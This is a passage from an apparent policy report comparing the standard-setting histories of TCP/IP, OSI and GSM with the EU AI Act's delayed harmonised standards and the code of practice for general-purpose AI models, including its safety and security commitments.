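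These explanations are difficult to separate, because public money paid for the free software and the free software built the user base. Later events suggest that the user base was the most durable advantage. In 1992 the internet's leaders, worried about limits in routing and addressing, turned to an OSI protocol as a possible replacement for part of TCP/IP, and the engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of adoption until the leadership chose it before the community had finished evaluating it.

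In 1996, the engineers who had outpaced ISO defined IP version 6 to replace their own earlier protocol. By 2013, the new version carried about 1% of internet traffic.

Winning the contest brought the internet protocols users and let the engineers keep control of how the protocols developed. The engineers' government sponsor also kept a role. Faveri and colleagues note that the body that manages internet domain names began work in 1998 under an exclusive contract with the United States.

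### How Europe agreed on GSM

In 1982 European countries ran incompatible mobile telephone systems. The Dutch and Nordic administrations proposed a common system to CEPT, an association of 26 mostly western European postal and telephone administrations. The new system would use a radio band above 890 MHz that an international conference had allocated in 1979. CEPT set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials became the name of the standard.

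CEPT was an unpromising place to develop the GSM standard. Haug, who chaired the committee, recalled in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that CEPT made slow progress and rarely achieved unanimity, and that its members often neglected the standards they had agreed. Dupuis, who led the French delegation, wrote in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that most of the operators were also state monopolies that protected their national equipment makers.

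Operators from 13 countries nevertheless worked together until 1987 on the system's aims and architecture, and tested rival radio designs in Paris that winter. Most preferred narrowband TDMA, in which several phones share a narrow frequency channel by transmitting in turn. The French manufacturer Alcatel promoted a German wideband design that performed well but was largely proprietary. Dupuis saw this as a conflict over whether a committee should write the specification itself or adopt one that a company had ready.

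At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, 13 delegations supported the narrowband design, and only France and Germany held out for wideband. Haug noted that the two countries' own engineers preferred narrowband but their superiors did not, and that the decision was up to politicians. The British delegate, Stephen Temple, found a way to avoid a break. According to Ericsson's *Diplomacy required*, the meeting would continue on a "working assumption" in favour of narrowband but declare no winner, so that the French and German delegates could go home without conceding.

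Three months of talks among officials, operators and Alcatel followed. On 19 May 1987 France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Bonn, which survives in the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*. The four governments confirmed the narrowband design and, at France's request, insisted on slow frequency hopping, in which a phone keeps changing channel so that no single source of interference ruins a call. France and Germany behaved like the follower in a coordination game. They preferred another design, but they valued a common system more.

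The British had also asked that the declaration provide for a memorandum of understanding among operators. Fifteen operators from 13 countries signed it in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. According to Ericsson's *All agreed*, it covered timetables for procuring networks and bringing them into service, as well as numbering plans and tariff principles. Temple (2007), in *GSM MOU*, treats choosing a technology and creating a market for it as separate tasks. The memorandum created the market by letting manufacturers invest in equipment knowing roughly when customers would want it. The American purchasing rule never achieved this for OSI.

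### From CEPT to ETSI, and abroad

Manufacturers could not easily work on the details within an association of administrations. In 1988 Europe created the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), where operators and manufacturers could draft together, and the GSM committee moved there in 1989. Dupuis writes that the work took three years and produced 6,000 pages of specifications. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* records that the committee froze the first set in 1990, that the Finnish operator Radiolinja opened its service in January 1992, and that 13 networks were operating by the end of that year. The operators' association, GSMA, reported over 2.5 billion users in 218 countries and territories in *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), which marked the anniversary of the memorandum.

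The United States, meanwhile, let operators choose among rival digital systems. Its networks used TDMA, GSM or CDMA, in which phones transmit at the same time and the network tells them apart by codes. The old analogue service also remained. A phone made for one digital system might not work on another. But the rivalry also gave CDMA a commercial trial, and Europe's next generation of mobile networks used a wideband form of it. Dupuis himself believes that CDMA would soon have displaced GSM if GSM had lacked frequency hopping. By choosing a common standard, Europe reached scale earlier but risked settling on the wrong technology.

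Political commitment only partly explains GSM's success. The Nordic countries already had a joint analogue system, NMT, which let customers use their phones across borders. Ericsson's *Shift of power* traces GSM's roaming agreements directly to NMT, though Ericsson, as a Swedish manufacturer, has an interest in that account. Manninen, in a doctoral study of both systems, also credits the Nordic countries with a great lead, which he attributes to their view that technology should serve society's needs. Their early start therefore gave them influence over the common standard, although NMT itself did not become that standard.

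GSM's other advantage was that no large group of users in France or Germany had to abandon working equipment. Manufacturers in both countries had resisted adopting NMT or its British counterpart as a stopgap, and Dupuis points out that this left the mobile market and the new frequencies there untapped.

Accounts differ on how much the European Community helped. GSMA's *Our history* lists the 1986 endorsement by the Community's heads of state and a Commission initiative to reserve frequencies. Dupuis remembers that the Commission "did not help much" and that its experts doubted the committee would ever agree. Reserving the frequencies probably helped, since it protected the project from rivals while the engineers argued.

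Setting the dates side by side shows how little the length of the process explains.

| | Work begins | Main text ready | First required or commercial use | Years from start to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | 1974, published design | 1980, Defense Department standard | 1983, ARPANET | 9 |
| GSM | 1982, CEPT committee | 1990, first specifications | 1992, Finland | 10 |
| OSI | 1977, proposal to ISO | 1984, reference model only | 1990, US federal purchasing | 13 |

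GSM took slightly longer than TCP/IP to reach its first users, and longer than OSI to produce its main text. But in the meantime nobody could open a rival mobile network without frequencies, which governments controlled. A computer department tired of waiting for OSI could load TCP/IP without anyone's permission. Delay was therefore much more damaging where a substitute was available than where governments could keep substitutes out.

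### Whether the precedents carry over to AI

Faveri and colleagues take TCP/IP as a model for AI. They argue that it shows how open, iterative work can outpace a rigid process such as OSI's. They also argue that companies' de facto standards will continue to dominate unless standards bodies develop standards faster. Their remedies include early technical reports and a hybrid procedure in which open-source developers improve a specification before a formal body ratifies it. They suggest measuring progress by whether a standards body can publish preliminary documents within 18 months of a proposal.

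The paper argues that a standard written quickly must also be transparent, tested and visibly adopted by regulators and markets. It draws a second lesson from TCP/IP, which specified just enough for different networks to connect and left the rest open. AI standards could similarly provide a small common baseline to which each country adds its own priorities.

Roberts and Ziosi argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that newer, more agile organisations should not displace ISO in AI as the IETF did on the internet. Internet standards let networks connect, whereas most standards for advanced AI are safety standards, which companies have less reason to write together without outside pressure. There is also little technical need for one developer's model to work with another's. ISO and its sister bodies can supply some of the outside pressure because they already work with regulators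 and have certification schemes.

Roberts and Ziosi therefore propose that the formal bodies standardise well-established matters, such as management processes, and leave detailed testing methods to industry consortia and AI safety institutes. They add that ISO has been moving away from the leading edge of technology since the 1990s.

The history supports Roberts and Ziosi on incentives. European operators wanted economies of scale and customers who could roam, and a university that installed TCP/IP could immediately exchange data with others. By contrast, a developer that adopts a demanding safety test pays for the test and may have to delay a release. If developers alone had to agree on such a test quickly, they would probably settle on one that required little of them. A process as fast as the IETF's could therefore produce weak safety standards sooner if developers lacked the motives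 that led users to adopt the IETF's protocols.

Running code would also be weaker evidence that a standard works for AI safety tests than for network protocols. When two implementations of a protocol are incompatible, engineers notice because data fails to arrive. A test for dangerous capabilities can run without errors on every model and still miss the capability it is meant to find. Early use would show whether the test is practical, but not necessarily whether it protects anyone.

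Roberts and Ziosi's argument is weaker where AI systems have to connect. They saw comparatively little demand for standards of this kind, but developers have since adopted common protocols for linking AI agents to tools and to one another. TCP/IP is a reasonable guide for these protocols, and the proposal by Faveri and colleagues to fast-track them has good precedent. Google's charitable arm funded the Faveri report and Google wrote one of the protocols, although Faveri and colleagues declare no conflict of interest and warn that such standards may serve a company's strategy more than openness.

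GSM looks like the better precedent for governments that want to end a deadlock, but they have less control over AI than they had over mobile networks. In 1987 they owned most of the operators and controlled the frequencies. Frontier AI developers are private companies, and a government can't reserve a market for a future safety standard by withholding spectrum. It can still influence the market as a buyer. Faveri and colleagues want governments and other large purchasers to favour certified AI systems, but the OSI mandate suggests that such a rule will fail if certified products are not available when it takes effect. Even if the rule were well timed, buyers would have a weaker incentive than GSM's backers had. The operators who signed in Copenhagen stood to benefit from the standard themselves, whereas much of the harm that AI safety standards are meant to prevent would fall on people other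 than the buyers.

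## The European standards for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It set dates by which companies would have to meet duties for high-risk AI systems before the standards explaining how to meet them existed. The standards came late, and in July 2026 the EU moved the dates. The American government had faced a similar problem when it required OSI protocols before there were enough OSI products to buy.

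The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by what people use them for. Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, law enforcement and migration. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, including medical devices, toys and lifts.

These standards support the Act's duties for high-risk systems, not frontier models as such. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, those duties apply to the tool. The model's developer has separate duties, for which the Commission has endorsed a code of practice. The European standards are therefore good evidence of how a formal standards process performs under a legal deadline, and of who benefits when it misses one, but they offer little evidence of whether such a process could produce a sound test for dangerous capabilities.

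### From request to presumption of conformity

EU product laws have relied on harmonised standards since 1985. In February 2026, the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. It sent its AI request (M/593) to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before legislators adopted the Act, and revised it in 2025 (M/613) to fit the final law. In its published FAQ, the Commission lists the ten areas in which it asked for standards: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system complies).

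CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts, who join through their national standards bodies, write the drafts. Commission officials attend as "European Counsellors" to explain the law and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft. Seven officials held this role in early 2026, five of them from the unit of the Commission's AI Office that supervises how the Act is carried out.

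A finished draft normally goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment through a national body, and then to a formal vote of the national bodies. Once they approve it, each must adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard of its own. This prevents fragmentation among the member countries, but they must all wait for the same committee.

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has legal effect under the Act only after the Commission has assessed it. For AI standards, the Commission has chosen to use its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often relies on. Under their checklist, a standard should be consistent with EU law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and specify tests that others can reproduce. Its requirements should also concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence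 or resources of the company behind it. This last criterion comes from ordinary product safety and fits awkwardly with a standard on quality management, which is largely about how a company organises its work.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the Act. From then on, systems that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, so an authority that suspects a violation has to disprove conformity. A provider that uses another method has to demonstrate conformity itself. The European Parliament or a member state can object after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

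As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate text. The Commission can do this only if no reference to suitable harmonised standards has been published in the Official Journal or is expected soon. Providers that follow the specifications receive the same presumption of conformity.

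Once CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline, the Commission had a reasonable case for using Article 41 to adopt common specifications. It nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any "at this stage", though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its stated reason was that standards work captures the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. Writing the specifications itself would also have meant settling the same technical questions with far fewer specialists. The Commission's reluctance probably meant that this fallback put little pressure on the committee.

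### Why the texts were late

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards in August 2025, about two years after the first request and a year before the first high-risk duties were to apply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 2023 | Commission makes its first request (M/593) |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts |
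| August 2025 | Standards due, under a request revised the same year (M/613) |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree to accelerate the work |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force and postpones the duties |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains the presumption of conformity |
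| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for Annex I products |

The best public evidence on the causes of the delay is the Commission's February 2025 review, in which about a dozen officials went through every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the relationships between the standards, and the standards' structure and scope. With six months left before the deadline, the committee was still working out what each document should contain, so the delay began well before any dispute over final wording.

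Much of the difficulty arose because the request was so broad. The same standards have to cover both software that ranks job applicants and software that controls a lift. A requirement precise enough to test in one may be meaningless for the other, while a requirement general enough for both may allow the arbitrary choices that the Commission's checklist rules out. The officials' complaint about the level of detail fits this explanation.

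The legal concepts were also new to many engineers. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and experts who know how to set a limit for electric shock have no equivalent method for discrimination in hiring. Adopting an existing international standard might have saved time, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, was the obvious candidate. The Commission assessed it against Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and judged it unsuitable. The standard and the Act differed fundamentally in how they understood risk and in what the management system was for.

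According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's first indication that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act came in May 2024, five months after the standard was published. In webinar slides, the British standards body BSI (2026) compared the duties in Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Neither standard covered a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 had controls for managing data, but organisations could choose whether to apply them. BSI sells standards and training, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies need another standard, but its comparison agrees with the Commission's own assessment.

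JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, and its size probably slowed its work. CEN and CENELEC evidently thought so, because they responded by giving some of the drafting to a smaller group. But size cannot be the whole explanation, since the same committee brought one standard to publication while others were still far behind.

The deadline was also unrealistic given how long European standards usually take. When the Commission proposed a reform of European standard-setting in October 2026, it said standards took six years to develop on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It had given JTC 21 about two years, even though the subject had few precedents and the law was still changing for part of that time. EN 18286 was adopted about three years after the first request, which was too late for the AI Act's timetable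 but faster than the European average.

Deliberate obstruction is also possible, as with IBM in the OSI committee. There is no public evidence that it happened in JTC 21, but the committee's minutes are confidential, so outsiders would be unlikely to detect it.

### The attempt to speed up

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures, with the aim of having the main standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standards.

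Members of the committee objected to the package. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN and CENELEC defended it as a temporary response to urgent demand. They pointed out that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that they had consulted institutional partners and the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests.

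This addresses concerns about secrecy better than concerns about influence. ISO also skips the final vote on some drafts, but only when the text needs no technical changes. Under the European package, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, which JTC 21 is to begin preparing immediately after publication. A critic may therefore find a real fault and still see the text published with it. As a safeguard, the Commission still assesses whether a standard fits the law, but it leaves most technical choices to the experts.

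The change in drafting may matter more, because most members of the working groups would now only comment on six texts that a few colleagues had written. Restricting the drafting group to active experts was a reasonable way to save time, but it also favoured people whose employers could pay for years of meetings.

The first published standard, EN 18286, is little evidence of whether the package worked. Its draft was only weeks from its enquiry in October 2025, so it was probably not among the six delayed drafts. It also seems to have had a final vote after all, because the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that voting on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. The six delayed drafts will be a fairer test, based on when they are published and how much has to be corrected in their second editions.

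### Moving the dates

In November 2025, with the committee still behind schedule, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin after the Commission decided that standards or other support for compliance were available, six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I products. If no decision came, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

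Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept those two final dates and dropped the link to standards. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. It gave providers of those systems 16 more months and makers of Annex I products 12. Its second recital cites the delayed preparation of standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators also referred to delays in setting up national authorities. The late standards also gave a respectable argument to anyone who wanted lighter or later regulation for other reasons, and it is hard to say how much of the postponement would have happened without pressure from those groups.

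Companies had more to gain from delaying standards under the Commission's proposal than under the adopted version. Suppose a provider of recruitment software has an expert in JTC 21. Under the proposal, a late standard could have delayed the start of the provider's duty, up to the final date, which would have given it a reason to prolong the discussion. Under the adopted version's fixed dates, a late standard leaves the provider with the full duty but no presumption of conformity, so it has a reason to help finish the standard.

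A conditional start would have protected companies from a duty they had no agreed way to meet, but it would have made planning difficult, because a provider might have had only six months' notice of the actual date. The fixed dates gave providers of Annex III systems 16 months' notice from the day the Omnibus entered into force. However, the remaining standards may be late again. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, but some will presumably expect one because legislators have already postponed the duties once.

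### What EN 18286 changes

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements and guidance for any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, following the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission took about three months to give legal effect to a text that CEN and CENELEC had spent roughly three years producing.

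According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, a provider that implements the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17. An authority would therefore have to accept the quality management system of the company with the recruitment tool unless the authority could show a failing. The company would still have to prove in some other way that its training data, accuracy and human oversight meet the Act's requirements. No authority has yet had occasion to challenge the presumption, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

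Quality management was probably among the easier subjects on the Commission's list. Companies have worked with ISO 9001 for decades, and a provider can follow an incident-reporting procedure even if no one has settled how accurate a credit-scoring model should be. The early success of EN 18286 is therefore weak evidence that standards on accuracy or robustness will follow quickly.

If CEN and CENELEC publish the other main standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission again takes three months, providers of Annex III systems will have only about eight months to apply them. Any further delay would shorten that period.

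The Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation on 6 October 2026 (date from Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts*, 2026). It would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission would set clearer deadlines, and the rules on common specifications would become more explicit. Companies could use interim results to support their claims of conformity. Other organisations could contribute where a need was urgent or highly specialised, and technical specifications from outside the European standardisation system would have a larger role under certain conditions.

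Those last changes could matter more to frontier AI than the shorter average, since four years is still about twice the time JTC 21 was given. A consortium or company that writes a good text early currently has no direct way to obtain the presumption of conformity for it in Europe. If legislators accept the proposal, such a text could have a better chance of gaining legal weight, which would make speed more valuable than it was in this case.

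### Who gained from the delay

Providers of high-risk systems gained most directly from the postponement, because they have more time before the duties apply. Some may gain permanently, since the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are treated more strictly. Every month of postponement therefore lets more systems onto the market under the old conditions. According to Legal 500, the recitals apply this rule to each type and model, so a provider may benefit for a whole product line and not only for the copies it has already sold.

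The delay harms job applicants, borrowers and others whom the duties were meant to protect. It also harms companies that had prepared for August 2026 and now compete with others that had not. Companies that expected to sell compliance services also lost some early business.

Developers of frontier models gained much less from the postponement itself. Their duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, but that extension is unrelated to the high-risk standards.

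No faster standards body took over JTC 21's role, even though ISO and IEC had published a management standard 31 months before EN 18286 was adopted. Their standard failed to gain legal status because the Commission had the power to decide what the standard needed to achieve. Publishing first therefore gave ISO and IEC no advantage in gaining that status, whereas on the simple coordination account it should have made their standard the natural reference. Companies can still use the ISO and IEC standard for other purposes.

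### Who took part, and who could see

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* announced the investigation in September 2025, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group that studies corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and that documents with such legal consequences should be subject to the rule of law, including openness. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

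The Commission disputed the claim of domination. It cited a survey, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also gave examples of their influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

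The survey is inconclusive. Its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission said it held no official statistics. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which the complainant wanted consultants to disclose. Even an accurate count would show only who was registered, not who wrote the text or had time to attend every meeting.

Funding limits how much time consumer and trade union organisations can spend on standards. The Commission pays average annual operating grants of €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation, which have to cover all their work on European standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with long procedures and the cost of participation. It also defended a central role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and will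 be the main users of the standards. Both reasons are reasonable, but neither shows that the balance between industry and other participants in JTC 21 is right.

Outsiders cannot easily check the work on these standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* to make the work more accessible, but the newsletter (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national bodies for details. CEN and CENELEC rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and the membership list on their platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

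In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for JTC 21's minutes and for affiliations. The responsible Commission department replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on affiliations. Yet the Commission told the Ombudsman that five officials from its AI Office could open JTC 21's folders. It said those papers belong to CEN and CENELEC, which keep them on their own platform.

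The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes part of the law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepted both judgments but argued that a standard becomes part of the law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It said that releasing drafts and minutes before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the complainant's suggestion to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the AI providers whose expertise the committee needs.

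That last objection is sound against a ban on conflicts of interest but not against a duty to disclose them, because a committee could admit an AI company's employee and publish the employer's name. As for the drafts, by the time a text enters the Official Journal, the experts have already made the choices the public might want to question, so access to the finished standard comes too late.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was not satisfied either. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the work, but pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

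On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to increase transparency around how two private organisations develop the EU's AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman cannot compel an EU institution to act, so the effect depends on the Commission and on the two organisations it would have to persuade. Her request supports the complaint about secrecy, but it does not show that large companies controlled the drafting.

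The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would partly address these problems. It would set new transparency and accountability requirements for standards bodies, strengthen obligations to include smaller firms and civil society, and make standards developed under EU law free to access. Parliament and the Council still have to examine it, and JTC 21 is due to finish its main AI standards long before any new rules could apply.

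## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

When the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, there was no European standard for meeting them, and JTC 21 was already behind on its standards for high-risk systems. The EU instead used a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote in about nine months. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

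### The duties behind the code

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *Generally Speaking* (2025) lists four duties. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to meet their own obligations. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

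The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

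The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six times its parameter count times the number of training tokens (word fragments). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. Its provider must notify the Commission but can argue that the model does not belong in the group.

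Compute is easier to measure than danger, but a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or to consider capabilities as well.

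Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. The code gives providers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it has less legal weight than a standard because following it does not create a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories have a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods.

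Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for getting a code written and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by August, the Commission could issue common rules itself. Developers who disliked the draft therefore could not expect to avoid rules by delaying it.

### Nine months of drafting

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, commented on their work through four working groups. Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. Drafts followed in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

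Participants had no vote, and the chairs decided which comments to accept. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. It had no numerical performance indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version. The final safety chapter has ten commitments. One commitment can cover several measures, so the smaller number does not by itself mean the rules are weaker.

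The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties it covers began. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then endorsed the code as adequate. The table compares the code with EN 18286, the first European standard written for the Act.

| | Code of practice | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose models | Quality management for high-risk systems |
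| Who held the pen | Experts appointed by the Commission | Experts appointed by national standards bodies |
| Who approved the text | The chairs, then the Commission and AI Board | National bodies by vote, then the Commission |
| Time to final text | About nine months | About three years |
| Further time to legal recognition | About three weeks | About three months |
| Legal benefit | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity |

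The absence of national votes only partly explains the difference. The code's safety chapter has a much narrower scope than JTC 21's work, since it applies to a handful of companies that make similar products. The chairs could also leave open some technical questions that would hold up a standard. For example, signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", but the code sets no passing score. A harmonised standard would need reproducible tests, and researchers do not yet agree on these for most of the dangerous capabilities.

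### The safety and security chapter

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover Article 53. The third covers Article 55 and matters most for frontier AI. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will manage systemic risk, and carries out a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

The company starts its assessment by listing risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how the harm could happen and estimates their probability and severity.

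Evaluations supply much of the evidence. The code lists methods such as question sets, realistic tasks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Companies normally have to involve independent evaluators and must justify leaving them out. After release, they must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety restrictions, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

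The company then compares the results with its risk tiers, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger precautions. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The company decides for itself what counts as acceptable but must justify the decision to the AI Office.

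Possible mitigations include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse some requests and limiting early access to vetted users. Every company's security plans must cover at least insiders and non-state attackers. The code describes non-state attackers as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Security duties end once the company makes the model's parameters public, because they no longer need protection from theft.

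Companies must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. Once a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must report the incident within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

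### What the companies had already written

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The code's chairs therefore began with several working examples of risk processes for frontier models.

The code's risk tiers are its clearest borrowing from companies' own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divided dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. High capabilities required safeguards before release, and Critical capabilities also required them during development. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The code kept this design and let companies set the thresholds, but added a safety margin and a requirement to estimate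 when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also requires companies to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and of every update within five business days of its approval.

The code's rule on whether to proceed also resembles the companies' frameworks, but it makes no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Leaving out this exception addresses a prisoners' dilemma, in which each company has reason to weaken its safeguards if it expects rivals to do the same. A company could still reach a similar result by arguing that a risk is acceptable because a rival's model already creates it, so the rule's effect depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines that justification.

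Manipulation is a better example of an addition. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its framework and said it would handle it through other policies. Three months later the code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. The timing is consistent with EU influence, but Google DeepMind had already been studying manipulation and could have made the change anyway.

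The code's largest addition is outside scrutiny of companies' decisions. Previously, a company could change its framework without explaining why to anyone. Signatories can still change theirs, but they must record what they changed and why, and their rules must remain at least state of the art. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

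### Who signed and who refused

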